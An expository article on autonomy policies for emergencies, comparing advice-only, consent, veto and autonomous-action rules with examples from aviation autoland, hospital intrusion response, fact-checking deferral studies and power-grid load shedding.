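# When human consent is required before an AI-backed team acts in an emergency

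## What an autonomy policy decides

An autonomy policy is an organisation's written rule on which actions an automated system may take alone, which need a person's approval first, and who prevails when the two disagree. Airlines, grid operators, hospitals, fire services, armies and IT departments all have such rules, though often under other names and scattered through manuals and machine settings. An AI-backed team consists of the people and automated systems that handle an emergency together, with the systems proposing or carrying out some of the actions. A system may be a switch that trips at a threshold, or a language model that runs commands on a company's servers. Most of the vocabulary comes from engineers' work on undersea robots and aircraft cockpits from the 1970s onwards.

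A recent aviation case shows what such a policy has to settle. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The Air Current reported that the aircraft rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Without extra oxygen, a person at that height loses sound judgment within minutes. The aircraft had Autoland, a Garmin system that can choose an airport, fly there and land. Autoland was ready to take control, but neither pilot had activated it.

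Garmin had decided beforehand what Autoland would do if the cabin air became too thin. The system engaged by itself, steered for an airport near Denver and announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. In fact both pilots were conscious. They put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The aircraft's operator said in a statement, quoted in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, that the pilots were prepared to take back manual control if the system malfunctioned. The aircraft landed safely. However, one success is weak evidence for a rule. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reported only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

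Garmin's engineers could have chosen differently. Autoland could have displayed a warning and left the flying to the pilots. It could have waited for one of them to press a button, or announced the landing and begun after a pause unless somebody refused. With both pilots conscious, a request for approval would have cost a few seconds. With both unconscious, it would have gone unanswered until the aircraft crashed. Someone also had to fix the trigger, decide whether a pilot who recovers may take the aircraft back, and decide who else may start the system. (On Autoland a passenger can do it with a button, as Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, explains.)

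### Authority, responsibility and two kinds of consent

Authority is what the rules allow a human or machine to do. It has two layers, the authority to carry out an action and the authority to change who carries it out. Autoland had both over the King Air, since it could fly the aircraft and take over the flying without a request. The pilots kept the second layer because they could take control back.

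Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome. An organisation assigns it in advance and judges it afterwards. Charles Billings, a leading researcher on cockpit automation at NASA, held that responsibility and authority must go together. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls Billings applying this to air traffic control, arguing that people will hold the human controller responsible in the end, which is indefensible unless the controller has full authority. People also need the ability to use their authority. If a company makes an engineer answerable for every automatic shutdown but allows two seconds to stop one, the engineer has authority on paper but no ability to use it. A consistent policy gives nobody more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they have the time, information and skill to use.

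"Consent" can mean operator consent, which is approval by the person in charge of the system, or the consent of affected people, such as a patient, a passenger, or a household whose electricity goes off. A doctor who reads the word thinks of the patient, while an automation engineer thinks of whoever is at the controls. The difference is easy to miss when one person gives both kinds of consent, as when a pilot flying alone approves an emergency landing.

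An operator's consent to an action is separate from the consent of anyone else it affects, such as a passenger. A surgeon who approves a robot's next cut gives operator consent, while the patient agreed earlier, if at all, to the operation as a whole. A grid controller who approves cutting off a district acts for the utility, without the residents' agreement. Since affected people can seldom answer during an emergency, a rule that requires "human consent" nearly always means the operator's. The operator's approval does not establish that the action is fair to the people it affects.

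### Four arrangements

Suppose a hospital's monitoring software detects an intruder on the server that holds the medication records, and the software can disconnect the server. The hospital can choose among four basic arrangements.

Under *advice only*, the software recommends disconnecting the server and an engineer does it. Under a *consent rule*, the software prepares the disconnection but may not proceed until an authorised person approves. Under a *veto rule*, the software announces that it will disconnect the server after a set time, for example sixty seconds, and does so unless a person stops it. Under *autonomous action*, the software disconnects the server and reports it immediately or later.

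The consent rule and the veto rule can look almost identical on a screen, where each appears as a message with a button under it. The difference matters when nobody responds. The consent rule then leaves the intruder with access to the server, while the veto rule lets the software isolate it, which cuts the wards off from their medication records. A hospital can also use different rules for different actions. It might let the software isolate a single laptop on its own but require approval before it isolates the server.

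These four arrangements condense the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Sheridan later shortened the wording, and Inagaki (2003) reprints the short version in *Adaptive Automation*. The right-hand column below matches the short version to the four arrangements.

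| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advice only |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice only |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice only |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consent rule |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto rule |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Autonomous action |
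| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Autonomous action without a duty to report |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | Autonomous action without a duty to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Autonomous action without a duty to report |

The last three levels are of little use in an emergency because people who do not know what the system just did cannot plan their own next step.

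In the early 1990s Billings gave the middle of the scale the names that pilots and engineers still use. In *management by consent*, the automation works towards goals the pilot has set, but needs the pilot's approval before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. The Airbus A320, an early example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until a pilot enabled it. In *management by exception*, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. Billings saw promise in management by consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the aircraft is about to do, though he worried that their approval would become perfunctory.

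Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception to early management theorists such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 advised managers to read only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the exceptions. In the 1970s engineers began using computers to mark the exceptions. The term is broader than the veto rule, which requires an announcement and enough time to object. A manager by exception may hear of an action in advance, late, or only when something has gone wrong.

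A single autonomy level for a whole system hides differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Even gathering information gives the system some power over the person. In an example from Inagaki, an engine catches fire during takeoff. The sensors may detect the fire, but the aircraft delays the alarm bell until it has climbed to, for instance, 400 feet, to avoid distracting the crew at a critical moment.

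The collision-avoidance system in airliners, TCAS, shows how widely the level of automation can differ between functions of the same system. Without help from the crew, it tracks nearby aircraft, works out whether their paths will cross and selects a manoeuvre. A voice in the cockpit then calls "climb, climb, climb", and pilots should begin the climb within five seconds. But the TCAS that Inagaki describes has no connection to the flight controls, and pilots may disregard the call when they are sure that it is wrong. The system therefore analyses the situation almost fully automatically but only advises on action. If an engineer connected the same computer to the autopilot behind a button marked "accept", the first three functions would stay the same, but the fourth, action, would come under a consent rule. Because a highly automated system can still need consent to act, a policy has to set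 the rule for each action separately.

### Why the loop phrases are too vague

Many policies instead use the phrases "human in the loop", which usually means that a person takes part in each decision, and "human on the loop", which usually means that a person watches and can step in. The term comes from control engineering, where a loop is a repeated cycle of sensing the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aircraft has several nested loops. The innermost keeps the wings level, the next follows a course, and the outermost sets the destination. A pilot using an autopilot is in the outermost loop but not the innermost, so these phrases mean little unless the policy specifies which loop it is referring to.

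The King Air pilots are hard to classify. They sat at the controls and had not requested the landing, but they could have ended it. One investigator might describe them as on the loop and another as out of it, and the policy would not settle which was right. "In the loop" is just as imprecise. It can describe a person who picks from a list of options at level 2, approves a finished plan at level 5, or, with some stretching, has ten seconds to object at level 6.

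A usable rule specifies the action, who must approve it, if anyone, and how long to wait for an answer. The hospital's rule might let the software isolate one laptop immediately, but require it to report doing so. The software could disconnect the medication server only after the duty engineer approves. If the engineer didn't answer within two minutes, the request would go to the night manager. An auditor can later check whether the team followed the rule.

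### What the scales leave out

The most persistent criticism of levels of automation is that they treat work as a fixed quantity, so that the person stops doing whatever the machine takes on. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. The title mocks the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that designers had used since the 1950s. Dekker and Woods would ask how people and machines can get along instead of who does what.

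In the experiment behind their earlier article on management by exception, Dekker and Woods taught working air traffic controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. They then put the group through simulated incidents, including thunderstorms, a communications failure and a loss of cabin pressure. The controllers faced a double bind. If they stepped in early, they had little evidence to justify it, slowed the traffic and added to their own workload. If they waited, they had to take over while the situation was getting worse. A computer alert did not solve this problem, because its threshold tended to trigger it too early or too late.

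No such air traffic system existed at the time, so the experiment is evidence of how experts reason about one, but not of accident rates. It still exposes a gap in Level 6, which gives a person time to veto but doesn't specify when a sensible person would do so. Dekker and Woods distinguish an *anomaly*, which is a process behaving abnormally, from an *exception*, which is a judgment that whoever is handling the anomaly, human or machine, is not coping or soon will not be. A supervisor needs to spot exceptions, but most alarms detect anomalies.

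A journal debate about an article by the human-factors researcher David Kaber raised other complaints about levels of automation. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes the article's complaint that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

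Defenders can answer that the critics expect too much of a scale. Parasuraman and colleagues start from the observation that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and they offer their model as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. Sheridan did not believe in a formula either. Inagaki quotes him as warning that comparisons of people with machines need data for each context, and that such data mostly do not exist. The levels are still useful as a vocabulary because, however well the hospital's engineers and software work together, somebody must decide whether the server may be taken down without human approval. The critics are right that most of the work remains after that decision, since the engineer also needs a clear view of the problem and enough practice to judge it.

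### What sets an emergency apart

Organisations normally take the most time over their most important decisions, but in an emergency they must make them quickly. A supervisor who waits for better evidence will judge more accurately but may lose the chance to act.

The evidence available to both people and machines is poor. Autoland announced that the pilot was incapacitated although two pilots were conscious. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on the newly automated steel plants of the 1970s, where supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing. The supervisors frequently let faults grow because they were unsure whether intervening would interfere with an automatic correction already under way.

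Some actions also cannot be undone in time. Propeller aircraft have long had devices that sense a loss of thrust just after takeoff and turn the failed engine's propeller edge-on to the wind without first notifying the pilot. These devices help greatly when they work, but several accidents followed when they shut down healthy engines. Douglas designed its MD-11 airliner to handle most equipment faults by itself, but did not fully automate any step that would irreversibly reduce the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

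Finally, the people may be absent or overloaded. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when an alarm warned of high ground. The pilots began to climb at once, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended during the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at the same time. A consent request would have given that crew one more task. Overloaded people may also approve whatever the system proposes, which is a form of automation bias.

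A lack of time or of available people is a reason to let the system act, while doubtful information or an irreversible action is a reason to ask first, provided that the person knows something the system does not. How much weight each reason deserves depends on how often the system errs, how often a person would catch the error, and how much harm the delay would do.

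## When asking first is worth the delay

A simple case for weighing these reasons against each other is a driver who has not noticed that the car ahead is braking hard. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares a computer in the driver's car that sounds a warning and leaves the braking to the driver with one that applies the brakes itself.

The computer makes two checks. It classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, checks whether the driver is already braking. If the driver isn't, the computer warns or brakes. Either check can go wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan write the true state in plain letters and the computer's verdict in quotation marks, and a vertical bar means "given that":

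- P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe when it really is unsafe.
- P("NA"|NA) is the probability that the computer registers no action by the driver when the driver is in fact taking none.
- P(IA|warning) is the probability that a driver who hears the warning initiates an action, in this case braking, in time.

A warning prevents the accident only if all three things happen. If the two checks fail independently of each other, the probability is

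P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning).

Automatic braking needs no response from the driver, so the last factor drops out and leaves P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA). If the three factors had the invented values 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7, automatic braking would prevent 931 accidents in 1,000 dangerous moments with an inattentive driver, and warnings would prevent about 652. Since no probability exceeds one, automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, however likely drivers are to respond.

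The comparison changes once false alarms are counted. In safe traffic (S), both designs raise a false alarm with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). But a mistaken warning annoys the driver and weakens trust in the system, whereas a mistaken emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. Safe moments also far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose the computer checks a million moments when the driver is not braking, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and misclassifies one safe moment in 10,000. It then produces 931 correct alarms and about 98 false ones, so roughly nine alarms in ten are right. If only 100 of the million moments were dangerous, more than half of the alarms would be false, even with equally good sensors.

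The computer could reduce false alarms by collecting evidence for longer before it decides. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this makes the warning less effective, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. The delay affects automatic braking less.

These formulas give the frequency of each outcome but not how good or bad it is, so they cannot be used to determine when the extra accidents prevented justify the extra harm from false alarms. They also leave out the consent rule and the veto rule, because drivers who get a warning have to brake themselves.

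### A model of three rules

This model is the reference's own and is deliberately simple. Suppose again that a hospital's monitoring software raises an alarm about an intruder and could disconnect the affected machine. In the model, whether the software should ask first depends on five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that the alarm is right, so that the action is necessary | 0.9 |
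| L | Loss if a necessary action does not happen | 100 |
| F | Loss from a needless action | 50, 500 or 2,000 |
| a | Probability that a person answers in time | 0.6 |
| c | Probability that an answer is correct | 0.9 |

"In time" means within the consent window, the period between the request and the moment when acting would come too late.

If the software acts without asking, it always disconnects the machine, so the hospital loses something only when the alarm is false. The expected loss is (1−q)F.

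Under the consent rule, a necessary disconnection happens only if a person answers in time and answers correctly, which has probability ac. It therefore fails to happen with probability 1−ac. A needless disconnection happens only if a person answers in time and wrongly approves, with probability a(1−c). The expected loss is

q(1−ac)L + (1−q)a(1−c)F.

Under the veto rule, a necessary disconnection fails only if a person answers in time and wrongly stops it. A needless one goes ahead unless a person answers in time and correctly stops it. The expected loss is

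qa(1−c)L + (1−q)(1−ac)F.

Let F be 50 for a clerk's laptop, 500 for a department's file server and 2,000 for the server that holds the medication records. For simplicity, L stays at 100 throughout.

| Machine | F | Autonomous action | Consent rule | Veto rule | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 50 | 5 | 41.7 | 7.7 | Autonomous action |
| File server | 500 | 50 | 44.4 | 28.4 | Veto rule |
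| Medication server | 2,000 | 200 | 53.4 | 97.4 | Consent rule |

Each rule performs better in one case, with the same software and staff. The consent rule does badly on the laptop because necessary disconnections never happen, mostly because nobody answers the request for consent. These missed disconnections account for 41.4 of the rule's 41.7 units.

Subtracting one loss from another shows where the best rule changes. The loss under autonomous action minus the loss under the veto rule is

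a[(1−q)cF − q(1−c)L].

So asking with a veto beats acting alone when (1−q)cF exceeds q(1−c)L. That is, the expected harm people prevent by correctly stopping needless actions must exceed the expected harm they cause by wrongly stopping necessary ones. The probability of an answer, a, only multiplies the difference, so it affects how much the hospital gains from offering a veto but not whether it gains. With the example's numbers, offering a veto is better once F is above 100.

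The loss under the consent rule minus the loss under the veto rule is

(1−a)[qL − (1−q)F].

Consent is therefore better than veto when (1−q)F exceeds qL, which here means when F is above 900. The accuracy of the staff, c, doesn't affect the comparison because the two rules differ only when nobody answers. To choose between them, the hospital needs to work out whether acting or doing nothing would be less harmful in that case.

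Requiring consent also stops being worthwhile when F is too large. If the software never disconnected anything, the expected loss would be qL, or 90. Requiring consent does better than that only while qcL is greater than (1−q)(1−c)F, which in the example means while F is below 8,100. Above that figure, even people who are right nine times out of ten would approve enough mistaken disconnections to do more harm than good. The hospital should then either bar the software from disconnecting anything or find a more reliable way to check the alarm.

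### The cost of waiting

So far the request itself has been free, but an intruder can go on copying files while an engineer reads it. Let W be the harm done during the wait when the action is necessary, and suppose that the consent and veto rules wait equally long. Both then lose a further qW, which leaves the comparison between them unchanged. Autonomous action loses nothing extra, so a veto now beats it only when

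a[(1−q)cF − q(1−c)L] > qW.

The probability of an answer now affects whether the hospital should ask at all. For the file server, the veto rule saves 21.6 units before subtracting the harm from waiting, so it is worth using if W is below 24. If the engineer answered only one request in five, that limit would fall to 8. A longer consent window brings in more answers but also raises W, so the hospital should extend it only while the benefit of the additional answers exceeds the additional harm.

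Emergencies tend to worsen both figures. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, an early researcher on automation that adapts to its user, as observing that people are least able to deal with an aid when they need it most. A hospital that measures *a* during a quiet drill will therefore probably overestimate it.

How much a team loses by asking first also depends on how many other requests are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can pass cases to human experts with limited capacity, and treats the loss from asking as varying with the state of the system. Suppose a storm sets off ten alarms at once and a grid controller needs twenty seconds for each. The last request waits three minutes before the controller reads it. A consent rule that works well for a single alarm may therefore work poorly when many arrive together.

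Sometimes a system can give a person the chance to act first and lose almost nothing by waiting. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes a system in some combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is coming. The computer does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard, but takes control if the pilot does not respond. Setting the takeover at the last moment when the manoeuvre still works gives the pilot all the available time. For cases with no spare time, Inagaki adds a level 6.5 to Sheridan's scale, between the veto rule and autonomous action. At this level, the computer tells the person what it is about to do and does it immediately. The announcement prevents an unpleasant surprise but leaves no time to object.

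Inagaki and two colleagues compared consent, veto and autonomous action in a simulated nuclear emergency. A steam generator tube had ruptured, and the operators and the automation had to shut off the coolant flow through a particular pipe. The researchers ran the simulation many times, varying the reliability of both people and machines. The veto rule gave the shortest expected time to finish the tasks, while autonomous action put the least mental load on the operators. Plant managers worried about overloaded staff might therefore accept a somewhat slower procedure.

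### Engine failure on the runway

When an engine fails as an aircraft accelerates for takeoff, the pilots have only a few seconds to decide whether to stop. They use a decision speed called V1, the highest speed at which they can begin to abort and still stop safely in the distance available. The standard rule is to stop if the engine fails below V1, and otherwise to take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing.

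The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and start to act. A blown tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and the alert may be false. Trained people can make mistakes even without an emergency. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, describes a Boeing 777 takeoff in June 2024 on which the first officer pulled back the thrust levers on hearing the automated V1 call, when he should have moved his hands to the control column. He briefly pushed the levers forward again, then rejected the takeoff.

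In a probability model published in 2000, Inagaki compared the expected losses from leaving the decision to the pilot and from giving it to the computer. The model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for costs that vary with the circumstances. He proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority to decide. Which of them should have it depends on the speed:

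- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has really failed.
- In between, the right choice depends on the situation.

The three-rule model makes this result easier to understand. Far below V1, the pilot has time to answer, and the aircraft can still stop easily after a short delay. Close to V1, an answer will probably come too late, and waiting for it uses up runway. The proof does not give a single speed at which authority should transfer on every flight. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other factors.

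Designers who want the pilot to keep authority throughout might try to make the decision easier. A conventional cockpit displays "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies under extreme time pressure. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead and found it more effective than the conventional caution.

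However, an "Abort" message that is right when it appears may be wrong by the time the pilot has read it and reached for the levers. Inagaki and colleagues call such advice time-fragile. They argue that it may affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves, and they propose a display that shows how soon the advice will expire. Inagaki reports that the same three researchers found in experiments that a better display alone did not produce decisions as accurate as those made when authority could pass between pilot and computer. This is fairly strong evidence against keeping a consent rule and relying on a better display to make up for the lack of time.

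### Choosing which cases go to a person

The takeoff model uses speed to decide who should act. Other systems can use their own confidence. In this problem, which researchers call *learning to defer*, a program either uses its own answer for each case or passes the case to an expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the basic condition, which is that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it is expected to prevent more loss than it causes. In an emergency, most of the loss it causes comes from delay.

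Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this approach on fact-checking. They gave 1,501 participants thirty statements each, and showed them an estimate by OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 0.7 were true. They measured how often participants were right at each level of the estimate and compared this with how often they would have been right by simply following the AI.

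When the AI was uncertain, people helped. At an estimate of 0.5, participants classified 62% of the statements correctly, against the 50% expected from following the AI. When the estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants did worse than they would have done by accepting the AI's answer. They gave too much weight to their own judgment. The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people. The researchers predicted these accuracies:

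| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI help | 67.3% |
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing the estimate | 74.8% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the estimate | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested all of these policies except full automation, and its results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Sending the right cases to people helped, but showing them the AI's estimate for those cases added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would still send a substantial, though much smaller, share of cases to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than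 full automation.

An emergency policy should not use these thresholds, because in the fact-checking task calling a true statement false is as bad as calling a false one true, and a slow answer harms nobody. In the hospital, F and L can differ greatly. Consent beats veto whenever F/L is greater than q/(1−q), the odds that the alarm is right. For the medication server, F is twenty times L, so consent is better unless the alarm is more than 95% likely to be right. If a needless disconnection did only as much harm as a missed one, consent would be better only when the alarm was more likely to be false than right. A single confidence threshold for every action will therefore be wrong for some of them.

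A system can also ask about part of a case instead of the whole. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divides the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. An AI assesses all ten, and a rule selects a few to ask a human reviewer about. In the simplest version of the model, the value of asking about an aspect is how much the human judgment still varies once the AI's assessment is known, multiplied by how strongly that remaining variation predicts the final score.

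A large disagreement between the AI and the reviewer is not in itself a reason to ask. If the AI always scores originality two points too high, subtracting two points fixes the error. But if it gives nearly every paper the same score while reviewers' scores vary widely, the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. On 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, consulting reviewers on three of the ten aspects gave predictions almost as accurate as consulting them on all ten. Tan and colleagues had no separate human ratings for each aspect, so they used a language model to extract ratings from published reviews, which probably makes the results look better than they would in practice.

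This approach is attractive in emergencies because it allows a shorter question. The hospital's software may have good evidence about the intruder but no information about what the wards are doing. It could ask the night manager whether any ward is giving out medicines, without asking the manager to assess the network traffic. A question that takes the manager ten seconds to answer is more likely to get an answer, and waiting for it does less harm.

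### When the numbers are wrong

Unfamiliar crises are the hardest for all these models because their probabilities come from past cases. Flight Safety Foundation's *Continued Takeoffs* discusses a business jet accident and a serious incident with a large airliner. In both, the crew continued the takeoff after suddenly discovering something abnormal, and the circumstances fell outside some of safety specialists' lists of typical risks. An alarm system that is right 90% of the time in familiar emergencies may do much worse in circumstances like these.

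An organisation seldom needs exact probabilities. For the medication server, any value of q below about 0.95 gives the same choice between consent and veto. Uncertainty about q does not by itself affect the choice, because each expected loss is linear in q and so depends only on the average value of q.

The problem comes from applying one rule to different situations. Suppose that 80% of file-server alarms come from familiar attacks, with q at 0.9, and 20% from new kinds of event, with q at 0.6. A veto rule for all of them has an expected loss of 41.8. If the software could recognise the new events and ask for consent only in those, the expected loss would fall to 30.6. But new events can be hard to recognise, and the person may understand them no better than the software does. Asking a person about an unfamiliar event helps only if they can find out more, for instance by calling the ward.

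A system can also learn from experience. Witwicki, Biswas and Zilberstein propose one that models its own competence at different levels of autonomy and updates the model as it works. This suits a service robot that meets the same kind of door many times, but it helps little with a type of disaster that happens once in twenty years. The data can also be lopsided, as in the problem that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies, where the system receives human feedback only on cases it chooses to pass to a human and none on those it handles alone.

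The three-rule model also assumes that people are equally accurate whether the alarm is true or false. But the engineer often looks at the same sensor data as the software, and a confident recommendation can mislead people who would have judged correctly without it. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports that participants in an air traffic control task made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid.

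If staff correctly approve 98% of necessary disconnections but stop only 40% of needless ones, about 92% of their answers are right, slightly more than the 90% assumed before. Yet the expected loss under the consent rule for the medication server rises from 53.4 to 109.1, which is higher than the loss from never disconnecting it. An organisation that reports only its reviewers' overall accuracy would miss this, so it needs to measure how often they catch false alarms. The boundary between consent and veto stays at an F of 900, because it depends only on what happens when nobody answers.

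The best remedy is to give the person separate evidence. When participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues judged statements without seeing the AI's estimate, their assessments correlated only weakly with it (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). When two judgments are nearly independent, each can be used to correct the other. But examining separate evidence takes time, and people have to make the effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, shows in a theoretical model that an organisation has more reason to give a person authority over a decision if it wants that person to investigate. Staff accuracy may therefore depend partly on which rule the organisation adopts, whereas the three-rule model treats it as fixed.

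The hospital can also underestimate F, the harm from a needless action. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, found that people's trust tended to fall when highly but not perfectly reliable automation acted without allowing them to intervene. If people who have lost trust ignore later alarms, the hospital should include that harm in F.

Some people hold that a person must make certain decisions, whatever the expected loss. A law can impose the same rule. Inagaki and Sheridan cite the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to control their vehicles in all circumstances. If this means that a human must always be in control, the convention prohibits automatic emergency braking, even when it would save lives.

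One reply is that people can decide in advance. According to a comment quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *human control principle*, responsibility requires that a person make each decision or specifically delegate it to the machine. Inagaki similarly argues that a system may take a life-saving action without a request at the time if the operator approved such actions beforehand. This answers the objection for a narrow, predictable action such as braking. It is less convincing for a system that can choose among many actions, since people can't specifically approve actions they haven't foreseen. The Future of Life Institute comment similarly predicts that the principle will be especially hard to implement as AI becomes more flexible and open-ended.

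The calculation can't refute a moral rule of this kind, but it can show how much the rule adds to the expected loss. If a hospital required human approval even to disconnect a laptop, its expected loss would be 41.7 per alarm, compared with 5 for autonomous action. Most of that loss comes from requests that nobody answers. If the hospital employed enough people to answer every request in time, with the same accuracy, the loss would fall to 9.5.

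## Sorting actions and delegating authority in advance

An engineer dealing with an intruder on the network has no time to estimate probabilities and losses. The organisation has to do that beforehand and assign, in writing, each action it can foresee to one of the four arrangements, usually with conditions. If it lets a system act alone whenever those conditions hold, it has made an advance delegation, which is a grant of authority before an emergency for a defined class of actions.

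Few organisations can put reliable numbers on every action, so they sort by rougher criteria that stand in for the calculation.

### The usual criteria

It is safer to let the system act without prior approval if the team can undo the action, because a person can correct a mistake afterwards. But the team must also be able to undo the action's effects. The hospital can reconnect its medication server in a minute, but that won't reverse a double dose that a nurse gave while the records were unavailable.

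Severity and breadth need separate limits. Severity is how badly a mistake can hurt one person, and breadth is how many people it reaches. Restarting one of a hospital's forty web servers affects almost nobody, but running the same command on all forty at once takes the website down. Permission to restart servers should therefore come with a cap, such as two servers in any ten minutes.

The team should compare the consent window with the time its people need to read a request, check it and answer. If the window is shorter, requiring consent amounts to banning the action.

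Some actions take away something that a person has a right to, such as medical care or a welfare payment. Even a grid company that knows its network better than anyone may have no authority to decide that a dialysis clinic matters more than a prison. The EU's code for grid emergencies, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), therefore requires a company that runs a high-voltage grid to submit its list of high-priority users, or the principles behind the list, for outside approval, unless national law already defines them.

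The last criterion is whether anyone has tested the system in the conditions where it will act. A good record on quiet weekdays is weak evidence of how it will perform in a storm. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, requires planners to simulate their emergency disconnection schemes at least once every five years, for power shortfalls of up to 25% of demand. A planner who has simulated nothing beyond 25% has no evidence of how the scheme would handle a 40% shortfall.

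Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, use similar criteria to match infrastructure tasks to four kinds of oversight. They would let machines act alone where people are physically too slow, as in balancing a grid within milliseconds. For steady operation and predictive maintenance, a person supervises and can take over. A person must approve restoring service or reconfiguring a network beforehand, because an error may cause major harm. In a large crisis, people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds, and the system works within them. Sharma and Pursiainen derive this scheme from standards, law and earlier research, and have not tested it in a control room.

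### When the criteria conflict

An urgent action that cannot be undone is the hardest to sort, because urgency is a reason to act without approval and irreversibility is a reason to wait for it. It helps to ask whether the effects of waiting can be undone, too. If malicious software is encrypting the hospital's records, waiting for approval to wipe the infected server may also cause permanent loss.

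The team can often split an action into a reversible step and an irreversible one. The hospital's software could immediately block the server's network connections, which an engineer can reverse, and ask for consent to wipe the server, giving people time to decide. If no such holding step exists, the organisation can approve the irreversible action in advance for a narrow trigger. The accidents with devices that shut down healthy aircraft engines showed that such a trigger has to be very reliable.

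A conflict can also arise when someone with a right to object does so at the last minute. The European Commission's code allows a party, such as a power plant, to refuse an action proposed by the grid operator if the action would breach a technical, legal, safety or security constraint. The operator must refer the dispute to the relevant authority. If there is no time for that, the operator must instead take an equivalent action that affects the refusing party least or not at all.

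If none of these methods works, the organisation has to fall back on the loss model, with rough numbers if need be.

### Load shedding on power grids

For decades, power grid operators have delegated a drastic action to machines. Automatic load shedding cuts off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. Electricity supply and demand must match from second to second. When power plants fail and demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 hertz (Hz), or 60 Hz in North America. If it drops too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid can go dark.

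In continental Europe, automatic switches called relays disconnect about 5% of a country's load when the grid's frequency falls to 49 Hz. If the frequency keeps falling, they cut more, up to a total of about 45% by 48 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. Storage units that are charging must start supplying power or disconnect before any customer loses supply. The European Commission also tells operators to avoid any intentional delay beyond the time the equipment needs. An older standard from SERC, a regional reliability body in the United States, required relays to wait at least six cycles of the current, or a tenth of a second, which is too short for a human controller to answer a request for approval.

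People still make the slower decisions. For example, a European grid operator may order manual disconnections to relieve overloaded lines, but it must send its regulator a detailed explanation within 30 days. It must also review its whole defence plan at least every five years.

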